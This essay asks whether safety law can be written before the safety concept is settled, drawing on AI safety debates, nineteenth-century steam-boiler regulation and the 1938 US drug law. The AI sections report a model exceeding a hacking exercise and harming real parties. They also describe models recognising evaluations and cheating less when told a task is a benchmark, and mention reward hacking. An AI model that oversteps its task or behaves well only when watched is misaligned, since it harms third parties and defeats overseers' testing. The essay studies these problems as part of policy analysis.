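# Whether regulation can be designed before the safety concept it targets is understood

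## What it means for a safety concept to be unsettled

Laws that regulate the safety of products such as aircraft, medicines, cars and nuclear reactors each rely on a safety concept, meaning an idea of which harms count, what causes them, how to measure them and how much of them people should accept. The concept for passenger jets is old and detailed, but researchers disagree about nearly every part of the concept for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are writing rules for these models anyway.

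Regulating before the safety concept is understood may or may not be a mistake. Legislatures have been in a similar position before, including with steam boilers and medicines. Saying that experts can't agree on what safety is can describe at least four different problems, and a rule that works well for one may be useless against another.

With speed limits on roads, the only open question is how safe is safe enough. Everybody knows what a road death is, physics explains why faster cars kill more people, and governments count the deaths every year. People still argue about the limits because they disagree about how many deaths a shorter journey is worth. With AI, people also disagree about what counts as harm, why failures happen and how to measure safety.

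People who argue about what safety means are often arguing about several questions at once. In January 2023, AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields held a workshop to find out what kept them from defining safety in AI. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond reported the discussion in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* and called safety in AI "a nebulous concept". A system might count as safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, if it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or even if it only has the potential to do less harm one day. These definitions differ on how much harm to accept, but the remedy the participants proposed began with a catalogue of harms, which addresses the separate question of what the harms are.

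### What counts as harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three rival conceptions of the field's purpose. The paper defends the Safety Conception, on which research belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Any harm counts, whether from a biased hiring tool or an AI-assisted bioweapon. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to preventing large-scale disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the tools of safety engineering, such as listing a machine's hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

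Most researchers would probably accept a broad definition of AI safety if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that many of them work and talk as if a narrower one were correct. They point to Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which first defines the field to include accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then singles out existential risk as its particular concern.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both, and that a safety concept that puts the two in separate fields hides this shared cause. They also argue that a narrow concept settles in advance which experts politicians listen to, and lets developers advertise their concern about far-off disasters while they resist rules on present harms. One objection is that a broad concept would draw effort away from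 preventing catastrophes. They answer that this work would lose its automatic priority but would still come first wherever it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it would not prevent more.

This is a fairly convincing account of a research field, but it is less useful to a legislator. A statute has to leave out much of the harm from AI that a conference can cover, because other laws already deal with some of it and no single agency could police the rest. "Judge each project on its merits" is good advice for a funder, but it doesn't define what a statute covers.

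In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, Rough (2026) reports that the UK government has taken the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, which is close to the Safety Conception. Rough still calls AI safety "an emerging concept" and describes continuing disagreement about the nature of the risks, their likelihood and the best ways to reduce them. Part of the disagreement is about what to examine. Technical researchers have mostly examined the system itself, before release, for reliability and obedience to instructions. Others take a sociotechnical view, on which safety also depends on the setting, so the same model could be safe in one workplace and dangerous in another.

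### Why failures happen

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

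In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the test to try to find out why the model behaved as it did. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. But simple ignorance is a poor explanation, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

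Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explains the change. Lawmakers could require the training if it caused the improvement, but if awareness caused it, that requirement would reward models for behaving well during evaluations.

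Older industries have better tools for analysing risk. Nuclear engineers draw fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, describes the equivalent work on frontier AI as nascent. Engineers developed many of the classical methods for bounded, predictable machines. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on voluntary reports, which tend to follow public attention more than severity. Many safeguards are so new that nobody has a record of how often they fail.

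Researchers do understand some safety problems. They can explain fairly well, for example, why models flatter their users. Developers train models on human approval, and people approve of flattery. Other harms involve no malfunction. Einarsson and colleagues observe that damage to society at large more often comes from widely used systems that work correctly.

### How safety is measured

Developers and governments mostly rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results. Testers may also underestimate what a model can do because they give it less computing time or worse tools than its later users will.

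Even a perfect evaluation would measure only part of what a safety rule is about. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated vehicles, divides the probability into how often something goes wrong in the system, how long the system operates where that could hurt someone, and how likely someone or something is to bring the situation back under control. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon bears on the first of these at best, and doesn't measure how many people will try or who might stop them.

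AI systems are also difficult to test because, unlike cars in a crash test, they may notice that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which the system behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

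A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, and if it behaves the same either way, suspecting a test every time does no harm. But frequent suspicion leaves testers with very few runs for comparison. If a model raises the possibility in 96 out of 100 runs, a tester needs about 2,500 runs to get 100 in which it doesn't, and those 100 may be unusual in other ways.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic had investigators read the model's internal states during audits, and a second model scored what they found. Awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company has not reported which way those choices went, or how far. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the effect more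 directly on a sibling model, using a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor (57% against 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that everything is simulated. Failed tests therefore keep most of their value as evidence, although passing a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

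### How safe is safe enough

Mature industries can put a number on acceptable risk. American aviation regulators want any failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

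A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours, so nobody can check the aviation limit by flying and waiting. Engineers have to calculate whether a design meets it from what they know about how parts fail. A legislature could copy the figure into an AI statute, but no one could tell whether a given model met it.

AI developers add extra safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of ability at, for example, helping with biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk, and that companies apply their thresholds in different ways. AI companies also largely set their own limits, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of disasters.

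Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Companies may choose different baselines, such as human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, their own previous model, or a competitor's. If the baseline moves, each release can be only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps rising. There is also no accepted way to add up different kinds of risk, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is harmless in every other respect.

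### Six forms a rule can take without the definition

A legislature that wants to act before researchers close these gaps has six legal forms to choose from. Real statutes mix them.

The simplest approach is the open standard, in which lawmakers write a general term into the law and let others work out what it means. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how rules for new technologies go wrong, cites the Sherman Antitrust Act as a success of this kind. The Act's first section declares contracts and combinations in restraint of trade illegal and leaves the detail open. To write an open standard, lawmakers need to know what they want to protect and have courts or an agency they trust, but causes, measurements and limits can be worked out later. The drawback is that people subject to the standard may learn what it requires only when someone takes them to court.

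A process duty requires a company to assess, document and manage its risks without prescribing a result. Lawmakers must know who is in a position to find the risks and roughly what competent work looks like, but they can list the dangers and set the limits later. The approach is weakest when someone has to judge whether a risk is acceptable, because if the law contains no criterion, the company supplies its own. Even the format for expressing a risk can be left open. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may use a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

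Lawmakers can also delegate a definition, leaving an agency, a standards body or the regulated company to decide what a term means. The legislature then needs to know only who is competent to define it. It should also consider deadlines, because the delegate may not act. Rough reports that the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, and that they had not used it as of October 2026. President Biden guarded against such delay in Executive Order 14110, which his successor later revoked. The order told the Commerce Department to define which AI models were subject to government reporting requirements, and set a provisional definition that applied until the department did so.

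Approval regulation bars the sale of a product until its maker has tested it and a public body has agreed, so the maker bears the burden while the product's safety is unknown. The European Union approves new types of car this way, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own. Lawmakers must be able to define a class of products and the moment they reach the public, and officials need a test they can learn something from. Lawmakers don't have to define a good enough result in advance, since officials can decide that case by case.

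Frontier AI does not fit this form well. Developers often use their most advanced models internally before selling them, so a check at the point of sale comes too late for some of the risks. Approval also depends on passing tests, and evaluation awareness has weakened a pass as evidence of safety. A rule that forbids release after a failed test is therefore easier to justify than one that permits release after a pass.

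A comparator replaces the definition of safe with something familiar. Parliament used one in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the law that opens British roads to self-driving vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", a phrase too vague for an engineer to apply on its own. A minister must write the principles that give it content, so the Act also contains a delegated definition. But Parliament required in advance that the vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To set that requirement, it had to know that the public already tolerates the risk from careful drivers and that someone could measure both sides of the comparison, but not why automated vehicles crash or what the ideal crash rate would be.

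Nolte and colleagues compared this Act with United Nations, EU and German rules on automated driving and found that the laws vary a good deal in how consistently they use "safety" and "risk". The British Act defines neither word, yet they judged it the most consistent, because it treats safety throughout as a matter of how much risk remains. The worst contradictions are in German law. One passage of the German implementing regulation forbids automated vehicles to endanger life and limb at all, which, taken literally, would keep every one of them off the road. Another passage allows danger up to the level typical of local traffic. Elsewhere, a third standard requires the test cases to show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver.

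The praise for the British Act is conditional because the ministerial principles did not yet exist when the review appeared. "As safe as a careful driver" also leaves open what to count. Deaths and injuries surely count, but traffic offences might too, as might inconvenience to the public, which the Act also mentions. For a general-purpose AI model, even the human comparison is hard to choose, because the model may tutor children, write software and answer medical questions, and no single careful human does all that for millions of people.

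### Proxies and misspecification

The sixth form is the proxy, a measurable feature that the rule uses in place of the thing lawmakers care about. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example is a "Speed Limit 55" sign, which is meant to make people drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but a numerical limit is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". Lawmakers need to know that the feature goes along with the danger, but they can write the rule before they understand why.

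They also need the connection between a law's proxy and its purpose to last. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls the failure of this connection "misspecification", a term from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant a fast finish. The program learned to steer in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. The score was the wrong proxy for what the designers wanted. A law is misspecified when its proxy stops tracking its purpose, so that it covers too much or too little.

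The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered too little. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and it wanted music owners to receive a royalty on every device that made digital copies. The drafters described those devices in great detail, but they excluded recordings stored on any object that held computer programs, which in practice meant hard drives. Digital tape recorders never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court found that the Rio fell outside the Act because it copied only from a computer's hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

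In 1992, Congress knew what it wanted to prevent and whom it wanted to pay, but the law failed because Congress guessed wrong about which machine people would buy. A law can therefore be misspecified even when the concept behind it is settled, though an unsettled concept gives lawmakers fewer ways to notice that a proxy no longer matches its target.

Nevada made the opposite mistake. In 2011 it passed the first American law on driverless cars, but defined them so broadly that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Critics soon pointed this out, and the legislature repealed the law and wrote a better definition.

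Corrections to a rule can also come late. In the 1990s the US government used processing speed to decide which supercomputers to restrict for export, to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. A compute threshold, which applies a rule to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations, is a similar proxy. As ordinary computers got faster, officials raised the export limit six times, from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then anyone could exceed any limit officials chose by linking enough cheap computers together, but the controls stayed in force until 2006.

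## Steam boiler rules written before explosions were explained

Governments used physical measurements as proxies for danger long before they used counts of computer operations. In the 1820s, French officials tried to prevent steam boiler explosions by prescribing how thick the boiler walls had to be. Engineers at the time could explain some explosions but were guessing about the rest. Britain had far more boilers but set no rules for those in factories until 1902. The United States passed a weak steamboat law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852.

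Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch (psi) and seldom exploded. After 1800, Richard Trevithick and other engineers used pressures above 30 psi, which saved coal but put much more strain on the metal. Many of the people in charge of boilers had little idea of the danger. Boiler-minders put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy with sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

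It was obvious why a boiler with a weighted-down valve might burst, but harder to see why some boilers blew up while the temperature was falling, or just as the safety valve opened. *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) lists the explanations that engineers proposed: water suddenly turning to steam on overheated plates, hydrogen forming where water met red-hot metal, delayed boiling, and electricity. A lawmaker who blamed hydrogen would want different precautions from one who blamed worn plates.

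### France prescribes the boiler

In 1822, after Paris newspapers reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the French interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of houses, which in practice meant banning them from cities. The Paris health council refused to apply the ban. It pointed out that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by putting more weight on the valve, so the minister's reasoning applied to every steam engine in the city. He withdrew the ban and asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution.

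The result was the *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* of October 1823. It covered boilers working above two atmospheres and required each one to be tested at five times its working pressure before sale. Every boiler needed two safety valves, one locked behind a grille to which the owner kept the key. It also needed two plates of fusible metal, an alloy that melts at a chosen temperature and lets the steam escape. A wall a metre thick had to separate the boiler from the neighbours, and a government engineer had to inspect the boiler once a year.

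Most of these rules didn't depend on any particular theory of explosions. The Academy assumed that high pressure was dangerous and that workers couldn't be trusted with the valve. The fusible plates did need some science. They had to melt at 10 and 20 degrees Celsius above the normal temperature of the steam, so officials had to know that temperature at each pressure. In a circular of May 1825, the administration told local prefects that the Academy had first had to settle serious scientific questions. The *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*, issued the same month, supplied a table of these temperatures. Steam at five atmospheres is at 154 degrees, so the plates had to melt at 164 and 174. The rule therefore came about a year and a half before the measurements that inspectors needed to apply it.

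Officials' practical knowledge was mixed. The advice they published for owners after the 1823 ordinance recommended putting potatoes in the boiler, because experience had shown that the pulp kept mineral deposits from hardening. It also told owners to refill the boiler slowly if the water had fallen too low, on the theory that water rushing against red-hot walls could make more steam than the boiler could hold.

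In 1828 the administration changed the test and added the thickness formula. It explained both in Becquey's *Troisième Instruction relative à l'exécution des ordonnances du Roi* (1828), named here after the official who ran the mining administration. Iron that has come close to its breaking point can stay weaker afterwards, even if nothing visible has happened to it. Most boilers had plates too thin for the fivefold test, so the test could leave them less safe than before. The government cut the test to three times the working pressure for boilers of wrought iron or rolled copper. To stop makers from responding with thinner plates, it told them how thick the plates should be:

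t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d is the inside diameter in centimetres, and n is the working pressure in atmospheres that the inspector stamped on the boiler. The formula subtracts one from n because the outside air presses back with one atmosphere. It multiplies pressure by diameter because the strain on a cylinder's wall is proportional to both.

A boiler 80 centimetres wide, stamped for five atmospheres, needs walls 0.018 × 80 × 4 = 5.76 millimetres thick to hold the pressure. Adding the fixed 3 millimetres gives 8.76. A boiler twice as wide would need 14.52 millimetres, but the instruction set a maximum of 14 because fire damages very thick plates. Under that limit, a boiler stamped for eight atmospheres could be no wider than about 87 centimetres.

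The safety margin was very large. Becquey's instruction asked for plates that could resist three times the test pressure, and the test pressure was three times the working pressure, so the factor was nine. Fressoz puts it at ten, counting a test at five times the working pressure and a further doubling. The extra 3 millimetres were in addition to this margin, to allow for bending, heat and wear.

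French engineers wanted plates this thick because they couldn't predict how strong a given plate would be. According to the instruction, quality varied greatly between sheets and even within one sheet. Fressoz reports that the engineers who tested the metal recorded its temperature only as "dark red", without measuring it, and that the administration refused to take the commercial grades of iron into account. The administration also had few inspectors, so a boiler that an engineer would see only once a year had to be thick enough to survive a good deal of neglect between visits.

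Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, found fusible plates on four of the 20 boilers in his area. The industrial society of Mulhouse objected that the locked valve was unsafe because nobody could check whether it was sticking.

*The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz's comparison of France and Britain, describes how the thickness rule ended. Industrialists complained that it stifled them and held back French industry, which was probably an exaggeration. French boilers did cost more than British ones, but in an 1860 government inquiry their makers blamed the price of coal and metal and the larger scale of British workshops. A better argument was that manufacturers who bought stronger iron still had to use just as much of it. Thickness had become a poor proxy for strength as the metal improved. A decree of January 1865 abolished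 the thickness requirement and the yearly visit by mining engineers, but kept the second safety valve and the water gauge.

The rule may also have helped progress. Its formula required less metal for narrow vessels, and Fressoz thinks this encouraged Julien Belleville to develop the water-tube boiler, which heats water inside many thin pipes. Belleville advertised it as explosion-proof, and the Royal Navy later bought it for its cruisers.

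### Britain leaves boilers to owners and insurers

In 1817 the boiler of a steamboat exploded at Norwich and killed eleven people. MPs disagreed about the cause, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In May one member blamed gross neglect of the safety valve and said the boiler's materials were sound. In July another said a committee had found both bad construction and a man who insisted on loading the valve. He proposed a bill to bar steamboats from carrying passengers until an engineer had certified them. The bill required much less theory than the later French formula, but it failed too.

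Fressoz attributes much of the difference between Britain and France to timing. Britain already had thousands of boilers by 1817. A new standard would have condemned many of them, and exempting existing boilers would have been unfair to buyers of new ones. France had only about 200 steam engines at the start of the 1820s, so it could set rules before most of its boilers existed.

British manufacturers also argued that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed rule, and that no one had a stronger interest in preventing explosions than boiler owners. Even scientists from the Royal Society admitted to Parliament that they knew less about the machines than the people who ran them.

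The argument about fast-changing technology was reasonable, but the one about owners' interests looks weak against Bartrip's figures. Recorded explosions killed 209 people in Britain in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Some of the increase came from better records and the spread of steam power, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. The courts also put little pressure on owners. Until the 1880s the only official inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if someone had died. The jurors rarely understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death.

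In 1854 a group of Manchester industrialists, led by the engineer William Fairbairn, founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, partly to keep the government from doing it. Fairbairn had studied how metal weakens under repeated strain, and he thought that the quality of the iron mattered more than its thickness. He also opposed insurance, fearing that owners who expected compensation would grow careless. A qualified engineer visited each member five times a year. Few owners joined, and the association never had more than about 2,000 boilers enrolled in the 1860s.

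In 1859 its chief engineer left to found a company that sold inspection and insurance together. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, and competitors had followed. Carelessness was less of a problem than Fairbairn had expected, because the insurers spent most of their effort on preventing claims. One company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 for insurance. Its engineers visited five times a year and looked inside the boiler on one visit, while French officials came once a year and looked only at the outside. The British inspectors also tracked corrosion and proposed repairs, whereas the French officials mostly checked that the required devices were present.

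Insurers set their prices by a boiler's size and, above all, its age, because they had noticed that old boilers exploded more often. They could do this without settling the argument about hydrogen, and they stood to lose money if they were wrong.

### The United States pays for experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury to look into boiler accidents, and the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society that promoted the use of science in the mechanical trades. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first federal money for private research, and the experiments were expected to cost about $1,500.

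From 1831 to 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular theories of boiler explosions one at a time. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), an economic history of steamboat safety, summarises the team's findings. Water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, so exploding hydrogen could not be the cause. Injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, although many engineers had believed that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

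Steamboat men on the western rivers thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could make a boiler explode. A team took boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure gradually until they burst, and the explosions were just as violent.

The experimenters also found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the fusible alloys that French law required, which made the alloys less reliable. Bache suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube to expose it to the boiler's heat but not its pressure.

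In its 1836 report, the Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress did not act until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. The Steamboat Act of that year required an inspection every six months but gave the inspectors no criteria. An inspector's only income from the work was the five dollars owners paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

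The 1838 Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court. This might have worked without any technical standard, since the owner would have had to explain what went wrong. But few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't afford to pay damages.

Congress had better evidence about explosions in 1838 than French ministers had in 1823, but made less use of it. Very few people on the rivers had seen the evidence. The Institute had printed only 500 copies of its report, apart from the version in its own journal, and confusion about the causes continued. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in his own report, which had a print run of 10,000.

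In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a second act for passenger steamboats, which required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and pump it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Cold water is much safer than steam for the test because it hardly compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks or cracks where one full of steam would explode. The act limited a new boiler 42 inches wide with quarter-inch plates to a working pressure of 110 psi, so it had to withstand 165 psi in the test. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this one, and could not permit more than 110 psi for any of them.

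An inspector could find out in this way whether a boiler was strong enough that day without knowing why boilers explode, but he couldn't tell whether the crew would let the water run low the next week. Congress dealt with that separately, by requiring pumps that kept the boiler full even when the boat was stopped and by making engineers renew a licence every year. Makers had to stamp their plates with the quality of the iron. Inspectors also had to reject any boiler that was dangerous from "age, use, or any other cause", an open standard that covered dangers the Act's numerical limits did not.

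The American reference boiler would have been illegal in France before 1865. It was about 107 centimetres wide and worked at about 7.5 atmospheres above atmospheric pressure, so the French formula would have required plates roughly 17.4 millimetres thick. That is nearly three times the thickness Congress required, and more than the French maximum of 14 millimetres.

The 1852 Act also required fusible alloys, and this requirement went badly. The Treasury Department, which ran the new inspection service, promoted the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a device that used the alloy to warn the engineer of danger in the boiler. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) quotes a steamboat captain who was so sure of the guard that he offered to stand over a set of boilers and defy anyone to blow them up. By 1855 the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats.

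Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well. Government chemists struggled to make an accurate alloy, and the engineers on the boats called the guards "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. By the early 1860s the guard was out of use. It had fared worse than a hand pump and a tank of cold water, even though it came out of the best research available. Bache himself had worked on a similar design.

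### Whether the rules reduced explosions

The best American evidence comes from Langlois and colleagues, who estimated explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers for every year from 1825 to 1860. They then used a regression to separate the effects of the laws from those of time, boat age and crowding, and detected no effect from the 1838 Act.

The 1852 Act had a large estimated effect. Its coefficient on the logarithm of the explosion rate was −1.049, which means about 65% fewer explosions than the model would otherwise predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). The equivalent figure for deaths is about 83%.

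But explosions had been getting rarer for decades, and most of the fall came before the effective law. The yearly rates average about 4.4 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.8 in the five years to 1852, and 0.23 from 1853 to 1860. Boilermakers and crews had been learning by trial and error, and ownership had become more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to supervise their engineers.

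Langlois and colleagues also estimated what would have happened without the Act by projecting the earlier trend forward. In 1853 the actual rate was 77% below the projection. By 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42%, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate stayed roughly level. On this estimate the Act saved many lives, but some of the improvement would have come a few years later without it.

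The study's findings call for caution because it is a first draft, it has only 36 yearly observations (eight of them after the Act), and its person-miles are estimates. In one test of whether the pattern changed after 1852, the study also subtracts a number that it should add. Correcting this error lowers the result from 5.3 to about 3.9, still above the 2.7 needed for significance.

A more serious problem is that better equipment spread at about the same time. The "doctor" pump, which fed water to the boilers while a boat was at the dock, came into wide use just before the Act, as did glass water gauges. The pressure test, the licences and the equipment rules also arrived together, so the regression can't separate their effects. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure test, which is plausible because it was the clearest difference between the inspections of 1838 and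 1852. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but their regression doesn't measure the research.

Fressoz compares countries over a later period:

| Country, 1882–92 | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

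The French and British systems were much alike by this period, so comparing their rows is a poor test of regulation against insurance. France had dropped the thickness rule 17 years before the period began, and its boiler owners were already forming inspection associations on the Manchester model. The American figure is a better argument for some kind of intervention. Apart from those on steamboats, American boilers had no safety standards, and the main boiler insurer had too few customers to make much difference. But many of those boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills, which would have been dangerous under most regimes.

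The 1860s allow a fairer comparison of the French rule with British inspection. Both countries had about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, but the rate for British boilers under insurance inspection was about two. Nobody kept a census of British boilers, so the national rate is based on insurers' guesses of 80,000 to 90,000 boilers for that decade. Owners who chose to pay for inspection may also have already been more careful. But British explosions fell from the 1870s as insurance spread, even though steam use kept growing, so careful owners probably don't explain the whole difference.

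About half of British boilers were still uninsured in the 1880s. If the insured half kept its rate of two, the uninsured half must have had a rate of nearly eight to produce the national average of 4.9. A voluntary system could work very well for its members and still leave workers unprotected if their employers didn't join.

### Steam engines and software

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1992) compared steam engines to programs that control dangerous machines, describing both as technologies that people put to use before they had the engineering knowledge to make them safe. In the 1994 version, she wrote that computers had caused few serious accidents so far because designers had been slow to trust them with safety-critical control, but that this restraint was weakening as the economic benefits became clearer.

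Leveson also warned against premature standards. The history of boiler rules supports her warning where a standard prescribed a particular design. France required fusible plates in 1823, and the Franklin Institute found the flaw in them in the 1830s, yet Congress required fusible metal in 1852. Once a device is in the law, officials have a reason to keep trying to make it work.

The warning applies less strongly to the pressure test, although that test also came before a full theory of boiler explosions. The French version was at first severe enough to damage the boilers, but officials could see the damage to the metal and lower the test pressure. They could also rely on a boiler to respond the same way whether or not an inspector was watching, whereas testers of the newest AI models cannot rely on this with the models they test.

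## Drug law that required safety without defining it

In 1938 Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe. Unlike the 1852 steamboat law, which set the pressure at which inspectors had to test boilers, the drug law didn't specify any tests or say how safe a medicine had to be. Officials, scientists and judges spent the next four decades working that out.

The 1906 law it replaced dealt mostly with labels. In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a short history from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Junod describes the agency's seizure in the mid-1930s of Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that its maker sold as a cure for diabetes. Some patients took it instead of insulin. To win in court, the government had to prove that the maker meant to defraud people. The maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with the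 same customers' death certificates, but the court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that opens with this case, the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

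A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. After the deaths, Congress added a section on drug safety and passed the bill.

### What "safe" came to mean

The 1938 Act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug was safe for the uses on its label. This open standard was well chosen because a method that nobody had in 1938 could become "reasonably applicable" later, so the required tests could change as the science advanced. The Act also tied safety to the label, so officials only had to decide whether a drug was safe at the dose and for the illness that the company named, not whether it was safe in general.

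Under the Act, a company sent in an application and could start selling the drug if officials did not respond within 60 days, a period they could extend to 180. This was weaker than requiring approval before sale, which is how the FDA describes the Act.

Officials started with toxicity, which they already knew how to test for. An American Medical Association laboratory had found the poison in the elixir once it tested the product. Reviewers asked companies for the full list of ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the results of every clinical investigation. They could also ask for animal studies, including autopsies, and they often consulted university specialists before deciding. In the 1940s FDA scientists published an outline of good trial methods in the Association's journal, with a disclaimer that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation".

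Judging a drug's safety required considering its benefits as well as its toxicity. A cancer drug that makes patients very ill may be worth taking, while a diabetic who takes a nontoxic powder instead of insulin can die. By 1941 the head of the FDA's drug division had issued a statement that courts later cited for the view that safety is a balance of risk against benefit. Junod reports that officials used this reasoning to reject worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes as "unsafe". They were therefore evaluating the effectiveness of drugs for serious diseases two decades before Congress required it.

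### Thalidomide

The best evidence for the 1938 Act is that it kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug was a popular sedative in Europe until 1961, when doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects if women took it early in pregnancy. The FDA's *Part III*, the next chapter of the official history, puts the number of deformed newborns outside the United States in the thousands. The FDA had not approved the drug, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had concerns.

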